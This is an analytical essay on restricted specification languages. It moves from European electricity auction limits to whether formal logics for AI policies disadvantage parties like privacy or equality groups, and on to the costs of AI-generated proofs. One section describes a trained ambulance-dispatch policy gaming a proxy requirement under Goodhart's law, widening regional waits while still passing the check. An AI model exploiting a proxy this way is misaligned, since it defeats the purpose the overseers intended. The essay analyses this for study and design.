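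European electricity auctions limit how many alternative plans a bidder can group together. In the day-ahead auction, a bidder can submit a group of plans for the next day, and the auctioneer may accept at most one. A power station can use such a group to avoid being asked to run for a single hour, and a factory can offer to use power in the morning or the afternoon but not both. With enough alternatives, a bidder could express any preference, but each group may contain only 24.

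*Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions* (Hübner and Hug, 2025) simulated how much profit different bidders lose under such limits. The simulation used German prices from 100 randomly chosen days in 2023 and three model bidders: a conventional power station, a battery, and a heating company that could shift its demand between hours. Each bidder forecast a range of possible prices, and an algorithm chose between 1 and 100 packages to submit.

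The power station and the heating company did well with only a few packages. The battery did worse with so few and caught up only as the number of packages rose. A battery makes money from price differences between hours, so its best plan changes more when prices change. Even if it chooses only one hour to charge and a later hour to discharge, it has 276 possible plans, more than eleven times the limit.

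Hübner and Hug also derived a bound on the loss. Suppose a bidder submits the best package for each of several forecast price patterns. Then

expected loss ≤ L · d(P, Q)

where P is the true probability distribution of prices, Q is the distribution made up of the forecasts, and d is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. L is twice the size of the largest plan the bidder can carry out. A bidder with a perfect forecast loses nothing, because a single package is enough. The same limit can therefore cost a company with poor forecasts more than a competitor with better ones, even if they own identical equipment.

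The simulations assume that no bidder can influence prices and that the auction always accepts each bidder's most profitable package, so real losses may differ. Many bidders in Germany and Luxembourg also submitted fewer than 24 packages in 2023, so the limit can't have stopped them from submitting more. Some may not have known how to choose additional packages, though.

The limit's history helps explain why it suits some bidders better than others. Practitioners told Hübner and Hug that it dates from an older kind of bid, which offered the same amount of power in one of several single hours. The operator of a hydroelectric reservoir, for instance, could let the auctioneer choose when to release the water. A day has 24 hours, so nobody needed more than 24 alternatives. The limit stayed the same when bidders began to submit plans covering many hours, for which it was far too small.

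Saving computation is a weak justification for the limit on package bids. The power exchange EPEX SPOT accepts up to 100 package bids from a participant if they are independent of one another, but only 24 if they are alternatives. According to Hübner and Hug, package bids are a serious computational burden only if the auctioneer can't accept them in part. In the German zone in 2023, 16.7 per cent of package bids allowed any degree of partial acceptance, but they count towards the limit like the rest. Meeus, Verhaegen and Belmans had already argued from simulations in *Block order restrictions in combinatorial electricity energy auctions* (2009) that power exchanges could relax their limits on the size, type and number of such bids.

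Another of EPEX SPOT's rules may hurt batteries more than the limit on numbers. A package may not combine buying in one hour with selling in another, which is what a battery needs to do. Bidders can link a purchase to a sale in a separate format, but they can't submit several such pairs as alternatives. Hübner and Hug also attribute this rule to historical practice and found no technical need for it.

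## Does a restricted language put some parties at a disadvantage?

When the auction rules allowed only a few packages, the battery lost more than the power station because its best plans were harder to express. A restricted logic could similarly disadvantage parties to an AI policy whose requirements are harder to express. To find out whether it does, we need a testable definition of disadvantage.

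A party suffers a loss if the scheme refuses its demand or accepts only a weaker or distorted substitute. It is at a disadvantage if this happens to its demands more often than to other parties'. The disadvantage is systematic if it results from the kind of interest the party has, such as secrecy, rather than from chance.

Some demands would fail in any logic. No formula captures "treat callers with dignity", so a party that asks for this can't blame the restriction. For a kind of interest k, let r(k) be the share of demands that suffer a loss in the restricted language, and r₀(k) the share that would suffer one even in the richest logic available. The restriction is responsible for the difference:

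d(k) = r(k) − r₀(k)

Suppose 60 per cent of demands for equal treatment suffer a loss under the restriction, and 20 per cent would suffer one without it. Then d is 40 percentage points. If the figures for bans on events are 15 and 10 per cent, d is 5 points. A 35-point gap between the two, in a sample big enough to rule out chance, would be a systematic disadvantage.

A restricted language puts a party at a disadvantage only if the party loses something it wanted, rather than just its preferred wording. Residents who accept "within 15 minutes" in place of "eventually" may be better off. One way to check is to find a policy that meets only one of the two demands, the original or the substitute, and ask the party whether it minds the difference.

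### Are prohibitions served first?

The usual argument for a systematic disadvantage is that the language fragments easiest to check suit parties who want to prevent an event. On this argument, parties who are owed a service, equal treatment or secrecy have to wait for a more expressive language, which may never be adopted.

This is only partly true of the ambulance dispatcher. The crew union's ban on long shifts is an invariant, but the residents' demand also becomes an invariant once it has a deadline and a counter. The privacy group wants a prohibition too, yet its demand takes more computation to check than any of the other six. Whether a party wants to forbid or provide something is therefore not the important difference. Safety properties, bounded horizons and GR(1) all exclude the same three of the seven demands, even when each is submitted alone. The privacy group's and the equality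 body's demands compare several runs, and the patient advocate's concerns what remains possible. If real demands about secrecy, equal treatment and keeping an option open have the same form, these fragments systematically disadvantage the parties who make them.

Seven invented demands can't show how common such interests are. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) provides some evidence about what the public asks for. In this experiment, 1,002 US adults helped write principles for training a chatbot by contributing 1,127 statements and voting on them online. Over half the resulting principles encouraged desired behaviour, while the developers' list focused more on what to avoid. The public also put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Only about half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. A request for a friendly chatbot is very different from a temporal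 formula, but the experiment suggests that developers' specifications are a poor guide to what other people would submit.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose between pairs of answers according to each of 185 principles, and compared its choices with people's in 1,800 conversations. Positively framed principles, such as "choose the most reliable response", matched people's preferences better than negative ones, such as "choose the least unreliable". Yet models trained on such principles followed the negative ones better. This resembles the claim that a restricted language serves prohibitions first, but the cause must be different. "Most reliable" and "least unreliable" mean the same thing, so the difference comes from wording and training, not from what a logic can express.

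### What happens to substitutes under pressure

A party whose demand can't be expressed in the restricted language can submit a proxy, a requirement that can be expressed and is usually met in the same cases as the demand. The next table gives a plausible proxy for each of the three demands that safety properties, bounded horizons and GR(1) all exclude.

| Party | Proxy | A policy that meets the proxy but not the demand |
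|---|---|---|
| Privacy group | the log never lists a diagnosis | the log gives streets for overdoses and districts for all other calls |
| Equality body | nobody waits more than 40 minutes | average waits are 7 minutes in the north and 27 in the south |
| Patient advocate | a caller who asks for a human gets one within five minutes | the system stops offering the option at night |

Optimisation can produce such policies without anybody intending it. Goodhart's law is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the developer trains the dispatcher to minimise the average wait across the whole area. Waits start at 12 minutes everywhere, and the north makes 80 per cent of the calls. Each crew that moves from south to north cuts the average wait in the north by half a minute and adds a minute and a half in the south. The overall average falls by 0.8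 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1 minutes per crew, so training favours the move.

After ten moves, the overall average wait is 11 minutes, but waits in the south are 20 minutes longer than in the north. The policy still passes if no single wait exceeds 40 minutes. Under the equality body's original demand, with a margin of two minutes, the developer would have had to stop after moving one crew. The optimiser is set to improve something other than the proxy, and it exploits whatever the proxy leaves unconstrained.

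Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a proxy that failed before any training. A home-care robot was supposed to respect its user's autonomy, but a robot can't check for autonomy, so the people writing its rules used the user's assent instead. If the robot found somebody on the floor, it had to call for emergency support within four minutes if the person assented, and must not call if they didn't. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbade the robot to get help for the people most likely to need it.

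A formal tool caught the mistake because it also checked the rules against a list of things the robot must remain able to do. The corrected rule forbids the call only when the person is responsive, so the robot needed a new ability to detect responsiveness. Formal methods can encourage a bad proxy, but they can also expose one, provided somebody has written down the purpose behind it.

### Who chooses the language?

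The designer has to choose a fragment before any party submits its demands, and could defend either CTL or GR(1) on grounds of speed. Both can express the union's and the residents' demands. CTL can also express the patient advocate's but not the outlying district's, while the reverse is true of GR(1). The designer is in effect choosing between the advocate and the district, though it will look like a technical decision and neither may hear about it in time to object. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, where whoever decides which options reach a vote can influence the result even if the vote is fair.

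The chatbot experiment shows how this can happen without bad faith. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a change to the principles could not give the chatbot that ability. They also kept only 95 distinct ideas, the number in the developers' list, partly because they thought their training method was more likely to work on a list of similar length. They had sorted voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares who agreed in each group. The cap of 95 put the cut-off score at 0.723, or roughly 85 per cent agreement in both groups. A statement supported by everyone in one group and 70 per cent of the other would have missed it. The researchers were open about these choices, but a limit set partly to help training still determined which public demands counted.

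In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that modelling limits adopted to keep computation manageable can leave stakeholders less room to express their values. They want developers to ask which forms of dissent the computation will foreclose, "and for whom would this matter". By dissent they mean feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the consensus behind a specification. A fixed fragment such as GR(1) is badly suited to this kind of feedback, since the advocate can't use it to object to the choice of language.

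Dobbe and colleagues propose giving stakeholders channels for dissent throughout development, from the first description of the problem to the system's use. Borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, they distinguish exit, the ability to stop using a system, from voice, the ability to raise a concern and have it considered. Somebody having a heart attack can hardly choose another ambulance service, so voice matters far more than exit in the dispatcher example. They also want to keep open the option of not building the system if serious dissent persists. Their framework is conceptual, so it provides no data on how often such channels change a design.

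### Concerns without accepted words

Some people may struggle to put a requirement into words even before the language is restricted. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker described hermeneutical injustice, a harm people suffer when their society lacks the concepts they need to make sense of an experience. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) contrasts it with testimonial injustice, in which people can describe their experience but prejudice keeps others from believing them. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) gives "sexual assault" as an example of a concept that let survivors describe and interpret what had happened to them. It also warns that researchers can do harm by relying on their own vocabulary and neglecting the community's.

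According to *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, groups can be prevented from forming, accessing or applying shared concepts. All three could happen under the scheme. Whoever builds the world model decides which concepts it contains, a poor party may be unable to hire anyone who knows the logic, and the fragment may exclude a demand that everybody understands.

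Only the first of these is close to what Fricker had in mind. The privacy group knows exactly what it wants, and computer scientists have a formula for it, but the restricted language doesn't permit the group to express it. Fricker's account is also about marginalised groups, whereas a restricted language can exclude a large hospital just as easily. A better example of Fricker's idea would be villagers who sense that ambulances have become less dependable over the years but can't say what has changed. They would struggle with any formal language, so their loss belongs mostly in r₀, and a richer logic would not help them much.

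### Who has written checkable rules so far?

SLEEC, a small language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, is the closest thing in practice to the proposed scheme. Each rule requires the system to do something, or not to do it, within a set time after some event, unless an exception applies. These time limits make SLEEC a bounded-horizon language, and it looks a lot like English. Residents could use it if they accepted a deadline. But the privacy group could not use it to compare two runs, because each rule describes a single run.

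Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, report the largest trial. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and drones that look for tree disease. For each system, one or two technical people worked with one to four non-technical people. Each group agreed on its rules by hand before a tool checked them for faults.

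In all nine systems, the tool found unwanted behaviour that the rules still allowed. There were 38 such cases after the participants discarded false alarms. The tool also found 20 situations in which rules conflicted. Sixty per cent of the repairs added a rule. Developing and evaluating the collection took about 140 hours, or 36 minutes per rule.

This is good evidence that professionals without a technical background can write rules in a restricted language. It is much weaker evidence about the public, because all eight participants co-wrote the paper and none took part as an end user. According to Calinescu and colleagues, potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose the care robot's tasks, but choosing tasks is different from writing the rules. The figures also count only the rules that people managed to write, so they don't show how many concerns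 never became rules.

Even these professionals had difficulty. In Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), *LEGOS-SLEEC*, eight stakeholders described writing the rules as hard and slow, largely because the first version of the tool didn't point out typing errors or undefined terms. The researchers then gave a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor a new version that explained faults better, and all four resolved problems faster with it. The psychologist took about four times as long as the doctor to resolve one conflict with the old version, and about twice as long to resolve a different conflict with the new one. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that some of the disadvantage comes from poor tools rather than the logic.

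### The case for restricting the language anyway

Defenders of a restriction can point out that a check that never finishes protects nobody. This argument is serious if an algorithm must construct the policy, because synthesis from the privacy group's kind of formula is undecidable. It also has some force if a finished policy only needs to be verified. If the developer retrains the dispatcher 100 times and repeats a 28-hour privacy check each time, one machine needs almost 117 days, and everybody else has to wait.

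But this argument only justifies refusing demands that take too long to check, and some demands outside the fragment can be checked quickly. The advocate's demand, for example, takes a fraction of a second. The argument also assumes that the parties who wait and the parties who are refused have equally good claims, and somebody would have to decide on other grounds whether they do.

Another reply is that few real requirements are lost, since GR(1) covers 52 of the 55 patterns in the standard catalogue. That is reassuring for engineers, but the catalogue records only what past users of model checkers wrote down. The chatbot experiment gives a reason to doubt that the public would make the same mix of demands, although its organisers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI and could not balance the sample by race using their recruitment company's data.

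Many excluded demands can also be recast with deadlines or extra variables. Most of the SLEEC rules are concerns recast this way. A party still needs someone who can find the right version, and needs whoever controls the world model to add the variables. It also has to notice what it has given up. Greenman and colleagues found that about half of the 57 students in one round of their study misread "p until q" as true even if q never happens. Such readers might accept "the siren stays on until the crew arrives" in a safety language without realising that the rule no longer requires the crew to arrive.

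The strongest reply to critics of restriction is that a rich logic favours parties who can pay specialists. Every requirement the scheme accepts narrows the choice of policies, so a hospital that employs logicians could add many subtle conditions before a residents' group had written its first. Skill does affect how well people write these requirements, since students made far more mistakes than researchers when writing LTL.

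A narrower language may not close this gap. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, most of them unfamiliar with formal methods, on signal temporal logic, which attaches time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Participants judged whether a specification guaranteed that one team would win a simple game of capture the flag. Their average score was 45 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing evenly among the three possible answers.

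Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (its rank correlation with score was 0.28). Shorter and less deeply nested formulas were not significantly easier, nor were versions written in English or as decision trees. Participants tended to approve the specifications they saw, and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the team to lose. Those who knew formal methods were especially overconfident. If time limits and short formulas don't make a language readable, restricting the language will not by itself put residents on equal terms with the hospital.

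Help with translation might do more. *The role of formalism in system requirements* (2019) argues that formal methods need mediators who know the method and can talk to ordinary stakeholders. Language models can already do some of this work. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a tool that uses them to explain in plain English how SLEEC rules conflict, and its use in two case studies with non-technical stakeholders. The need for specialists is therefore a weaker reason to restrict the language than it used to be, although a party that relies on a translator still has to trust the translation.

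Finally, a party that can't use the formal process may have other protection. Data protection law applies to the ambulance log regardless of what the verifier checks, testers can look for leaks, and a review board can reject a policy even if nobody has proved it unsafe. People who work on formal rules expect other safeguards like these. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), for instance, calls an ethical review of the whole system essential even after the rules are in place.

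These protections are valuable, but they are weaker than a proof. If the log leaks in one run in 10,000, then 10,000 independent test runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing the leak, and testers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. When interests conflict, the developer can't trade away a proved requirement, so if crews or money run short, cuts will tend to fall on unproved requirements. The parties outside the formal process could end up worse off than if the scheme had proved nothing for anyone.

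### A study that would measure the disadvantage

No published study appears to have measured d(k), or even counted refusals for each kind of interest. The work on SLEEC comes closest, but it would have to start with what people want before they know which language they must use.

Researchers could choose one system, such as a real dispatch service, and recruit organisations and people it affects, including patients and callers. Each would state its demands in plain words. Coders who didn't know who had made each demand would sort the demands by kind of interest. Two logicians, working separately, would then try to write each demand in the restricted fragment and in a much richer logic. If a demand didn't fit, they would write the closest substitute they could find.

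Software could then search for runs or policies that meet either the substitute or the logicians' formula in the richer logic, but not both. The researchers would describe these to the party as short stories and ask whether it would still accept the substitute. They would also need to ask whether the richer formula was right, because plain-language requirements can be wrong too. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on modernising an old software system, reports that only 66 per cent of the requirements counted as correct when its stricter standard was applied to the stakeholders' ratings.

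The study would need about 82 demands of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between loss rates of 20 and 40 per cent. It would need more if some parties submitted several demands, since demands from the same party would tend to be similar. Half the parties, chosen at random, should learn the rules of the fragment before stating their demands. If they asked for secrecy or equal treatment less often than the other half, the restriction would be doing harm that would not show up in a count of refusals.

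## What could replace a single fixed fragment?

A scheme's designers don't have to choose one fragment for everybody. They could let the verification work grow with the difficulty of the demands, approximate demands that are hard to check, give each party a fixed amount of computing time, limit the use of constructs that take a lot of computation to check, or accept any demand that comes with a proof. The choice depends on whether each option limits the computation, what it lets parties demand, and who bears any remaining loss.

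### Paying for the distance from GR(1)

A developer with even one requirement outside GR(1) has to switch to a much slower tool for full LTL. Ehlers and Khalimov designed their method to make this change gradual. The start and step conditions still define a game, but the recurring part can be any LTL formula.

The method replaces that formula with a chain of tests on runs. A run passes a test if the test's condition holds from some point on, and every run that passes a test also passes the ones before it. A run satisfies the requirement if it passes an even number of tests, including zero. The residents' and the outlying district's demands, which together have no GR(1) formula, need three tests.

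| Test | A run passes if |
|---|---|
| 1 | at some point the district has its last standby crew, or a caller waits for ever |
| 2 | at some point the last crew returns to base and the district has its last standby crew |
| 3 | it passes test 2 and a caller waits for ever |

If crews keep returning but the district stops getting standby crews, the run passes only test 1 and fails the joint demand. If crews stop returning but every caller is served, the run passes tests 1 and 2 and meets the demand.

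The method turns the chain into nested loops like those of GR(1) synthesis, with one more loop than there are tests. A single GR(1) formula needs at most two tests and therefore the usual three loops, while the joint demand needs four. In a simple implementation, each extra loop can multiply the worst-case number of steps by the number of states. The chain depends only on which runs satisfy the formula, so a clumsily worded GR(1) requirement adds no loops.

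Ehlers and Khalimov tried the method on 80 problems about lifts, a bus controller and a delivery robot, with up to 77 yes/no variables. It was faster than Strix, a leading tool for full LTL, which tried to list the states of the game one by one, and roughly ten times as fast as the standard symbolic approach. On pure GR(1) problems it was about as fast as a specialised tool, but only when excluding the time spent translating formulas into automata. For a lift with 20 floors, translation took 650 of the 670 seconds.

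That translation can still take double exponential time, so the method doesn't bound the computation. If one party's formula is slow to translate, all the parties have to wait for the policy. All 80 problems were solvable, so they don't show how quickly the method would detect a conflict between the demands of real parties. The method would let the hospital ask for a plan that eventually settles, alongside everyone else's demands, but it would not help the privacy group, the equality body or the patient advocate, whose demands LTL cannot express.

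### A stronger or a weaker substitute

The scheme could instead replace a demand that doesn't fit the fragment with one that does, as long as everybody knows whether the replacement is stronger or weaker than the original. One requirement is stronger than another if every run that satisfies it also satisfies the other, but not the reverse. The hospital's demand for a settled plan can be approximated in GR(1) by either a stronger or a weaker requirement.

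| | Stronger substitute | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | the plan changes at most ten times | again and again, the plan goes 30 days without a change |
| If the policy passes | the plan always settles | the plan may never settle |
| If the policy fails | the plan may still always settle | in some run, the plan never settles |
| A policy it misjudges | one that settles after the eleventh change | one that changes the plan every 31 days for ever |
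| Values of the extra counter | 12 | 43,201, counting in minutes |

Under the weaker version, the hospital bears the loss. The stronger version protects the hospital but shifts the loss to anyone who would have preferred a policy it rules out, and it may even make the parties' joint demands impossible to meet.

Neither substitute is worth using on a finished policy. At ten million steps a second, checking the exact demand on a million transitions takes 0.1 seconds. The substitutes' counters raise that to 1.2 seconds for the stronger version and up to 72 minutes for the weaker one. The substitutes are useful only in synthesis, where they keep the problem inside GR(1).

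For the privacy group's demand, by contrast, a stronger substitute could save more than a day of checking. Suppose the log must list every call as it comes in, giving its district and nothing else. Two runs with the same calls then have the same log, whatever the diagnoses. This requirement is an invariant that takes 0.1 seconds to check, compared with up to 28 hours for the original. The log must include every call because a dispatcher could otherwise reveal overdoses by leaving out those calls. Residents and journalists who wanted to know when ambulances arrived could not find out from this log.

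This demand has no useful weaker substitute if the language describes only single runs. For any run, a dispatcher that publishes that run's log whatever happens reveals nothing, so it meets the group's demand, yet it can produce that run. A weaker requirement would have to accept this dispatcher and therefore allow the run. Since this holds for every run, the requirement would have to allow everything. The proxy "the log never lists a diagnosis" is neither stronger nor weaker than the demand. A log that says "overdose" for every call violates the proxy without revealing anything.

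When a requirement has both a stronger and a weaker substitute that are easy to check, a verifier can accept any policy that passes the stronger one, reject any that fails the weaker one, and run the exact check only on the rest.

### An equal computing budget for each party

A scheme could drop the common language and give each party equal computing time. If the seven parties share 35 hours on one machine, each gets five hours to check the finished policy. The area has 30,000 addresses and ten districts.

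| Party | Time needed | Result after five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crew union | 0.1 seconds | finished |
| Residents | 2.5 hours | finished |
| Outlying district | 1 second for all ten districts | finished |
| Hospital | 0.1 seconds | finished |
| Privacy group | up to 28 hours | possibly unfinished |
| Equality body | 6 seconds | finished |
| Patient advocate | 0.3 seconds | finished |

Giving each party an equal computing budget puts a firm limit on the total computation and lets parties demand anything an algorithm can check. But it doesn't protect them all equally. Five parties' checks finish within eight seconds in total, while the privacy group may run out of time with most pairs of states unexamined. Even if the group has found no leak by then, it can't prove there is none, because the remaining pairs could contain one.

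Somebody must also decide whether the policy passes or fails when a check doesn't finish. If it passes, the privacy group has no protection. If it fails, any party can block the policy by submitting a demand that takes too long to check.

The privacy group's disadvantage grows with the size of the world model, which the group may not control. If the model becomes ten times larger, the union needs one second instead of a tenth of a second, but the privacy group needs up to 2,800 hours, or almost 117 days. To be sure of finishing in five hours, the privacy group would need a model with at most about 424,000 transitions, less than half the original size.

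Passing on unused time would solve the problem in this example, because the other six parties leave about 27.5 hours, enough for the privacy group to finish. The rule would then be closer to giving each party the time it needs, and it would work only while most demands took little time to check. The scheme would also have to stop organisations from splitting in two to get a second time budget. Separate budgets make little sense for synthesis, because the algorithm has to find one policy that satisfies everyone.

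### Rationing costly constructs

Doyle and Patil suggested limiting the use of a construct that is slow to process, instead of forbidding it. They compared this to limiting nested clauses in ordinary speech. Grammar allows unlimited nesting, which in theory makes sentences slow to parse. But people can't follow more than three or four levels, so a limit at that depth would lose almost nothing. Doyle and Patil thought a system might similarly stay fast if it allowed a limited number of "or" statements of limited size.

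In the ambulance scheme, a party might be allowed to require that at least one of up to five stations is staffed throughout. This multiplies the work of checking by at most 2⁵, or 32, so limiting the number of stations each party can name is enough to keep checking manageable. A synthesis algorithm, however, may have to track all the parties' stations at once. If seven parties each name five stations with no overlap, there are 2³⁵ combinations, or about 34 billion.

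Synthesis therefore needs a limit for the whole group, which somebody then has to divide among the parties. If the developer can handle only two different sets of recurring assumptions, for instance, seven parties have to agree on which two. Parties lose out if they come late, or if their demands need long lists because they operate at many sites.

The limit also has to apply to the right feature. For example, capping the nesting of "until" doesn't make LTL checking tractable. Doyle and Patil added that making users cautious about slow constructs may even be enough. That might work for an engineer who has to wait for the answer, but it is less likely to work when the party protected by a requirement shares the wait with everyone else.

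### Accepting any demand that comes with a proof

A party could also use any logic it liked, provided somebody supplied a proof that the policy meets its demand, in a form that a program such as Lean can check step by step. All seven demands would then be admissible. The scheme would only have to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one, and it could limit that work by capping the proof's length.

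Until recently, this would have favoured wealthy parties. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, as it stood in 2009. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code.

AI has made verification much cheaper. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents verified cryptographic code for a few dollars per line, though the cost varied widely between algorithms and models. Verifying seL4 cost $300 per line, assuming an expert's day costs $600, so the saving is roughly a hundredfold. This comparison is only rough because the two projects verified different code.

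Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes agents that proved every theorem in a program verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per theorem. The system tested in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) had the best success rate on all five of the paper's benchmarks and solved every problem in two of them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that verified security software needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand.

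The price still depends heavily on the theorem. A full run over 244 theorems cost less than a cent per theorem in *VERITAS* (2026). *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives an average of $12.60 per problem for another system and calls such costs prohibitive. At $12.60 each, the 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals in seL4's records would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. A hospital trust might be able to pay that, but a residents' group could not.

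The largest project so far involved compiled programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They show that programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they cover only 239 fuzz-test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computer. These requirements apply to single runs, so the proofs give little indication of the effort needed to prove the privacy group's comparison between runs.

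The change has been even larger in mathematics. An old rule of thumb allowed 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours, almost 8,000 times faster, although this compares people's working hours with computers' running time.

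### What cheap proofs leave unsolved

Cheap proofs weaken the case for restricting the language, because a requirement that is hard to verify in the worst case may still have a proof that costs a few dollars. But this isn't guaranteed for every requirement. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some true LTL requirements have no polynomial-length proof that a program can check in polynomial time, however much proof search improves. A cap on proof length would therefore reject some requirements that the policy meets.

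Even checking a formal proof can take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

If the policy breaks a demand, there is no proof of compliance to find. But a week of failed search doesn't show whether the policy breaks the demand or compliance is just hard to prove, so the scheme should also accept evidence of a violation. The residents could show one run in which a caller waits forever, and the privacy group would need two runs with different logs. Showing that no policy can meet a demand requires a different proof, that outside events can defeat every possible policy.

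A proof also protects a party only if it proves the right statement. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it does not exclude zero. That error at least prevents a proof, but an error that makes a requirement too weak is more dangerous because the proof then succeeds. OpenAI released Lean code with many of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in around 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a union that received a file labelled "proof" might easily assume so.

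*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Philipp's project supports this, since the prover missed some defects that tests or human reviewers caught. The VeriContest agents also worked from specifications that the benchmark supplied, and it is not yet clear how well their results carry over to specifications written from scratch.

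Who bears the remaining loss depends on who has to supply the proof. A stakeholder who has to supply it needs money, access to the policy and a new proof whenever the developer retrains the policy. The developer already has the policy and can change it to make a proof easier. It would be fairer to require the developer, by a fixed date, to either prove that the policy meets a demand or show a violation, though some demands would still end with neither.

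### Learning a requirement from examples

Easy verification doesn't help a party that can't write its demand as a formula. Such a party might find it easier to label example runs as good or bad. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that learns formulas from such examples. The tool fixes the GR(1) form in advance and searches for simple conditions to fill it in, until the formula accepts every good run and rejects every bad one.

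For each problem, the tool had three minutes to find a formula from 20 good and 20 bad runs. It succeeded on all 60 problems whose original specifications were in GR(1), while an existing tool that searches full LTL succeeded on 33. On 60 problems from outside GR(1), it succeeded on 38 and the other tool on 18. For each of the 98 formulas it learned, there is a policy that can satisfy it.

The tool succeeds if its rule separates the 40 examples, which is much easier than recovering what a party wanted. Suppose crew 4 happens to be off duty in every example where a caller waits too long. The tool could learn that crew 4 must keep coming on duty, a simple rule that fits the examples but doesn't limit how long callers wait. When the original demand lies outside GR(1), the party may get a substitute without knowing whether it is stronger, weaker or neither.

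The labels in these tests came from existing formulas, so the results don't show whether residents could label runs reliably. Each run had a beginning and a loop that repeats forever, which would be odd for a resident to judge. The privacy group, the equality body and the patient advocate couldn't use the tool at all, because no single run is good or bad by their standards. Learning from examples could help residents who lack a logician, but it doesn't fill the gaps in what GR(1) can express.

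### Whose guarantee gives way?

A specification may also need to change after deployment, when events break one of its assumptions. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a method that weakens the assumptions just enough to allow the run that broke them. If no policy can then meet all the guarantees, the method weakens the guarantees too.

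Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a controller that grants two devices access to a shared bus, assuming the bus is never locked. When the bus does lock, an earlier repair method drops both that assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. A gentler repair assumes instead that the bus keeps becoming available again, and it preserves every guarantee. In all five of their case studies, they found an adaptation that kept the guarantees in full. The search was slow, though, and went through more than 4,500 candidate specifications for a mine pump.

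Sometimes a guarantee has to be weakened. In a simplified version of the mine example, the pump must run when the water is high and must stop when there is methane, and the specification assumes that the two never happen together. If they do, weakening either rule would resolve the conflict, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one. Someone who knows that methane is explosive will keep the second rule. Georgescu and colleagues' method therefore keeps both options and lets a stakeholder who understands the situation choose.

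The dispatcher could face a harder version of this choice. Suppose residents have a 15-minute deadline, the union has its ban on sending out crews after 12 hours of work, and both requirements depend on always having enough rested crews. If there aren't enough one night, the scheme can let tired crews go out or let some callers wait longer, and the parties will disagree about which is worse.

Georgescu and colleagues suggest priorities or weights for such cases, but they warn that stakeholders in large projects may not understand the adaptation well enough to set them. They also found that the choice of counterexample can determine which guarantee the method considers weakening. Whoever runs the tool could therefore decide between the union and the residents without either noticing. To prevent this, the parties would need to agree on priorities before anything fails, or at least have the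 right to see every candidate the tool finds.
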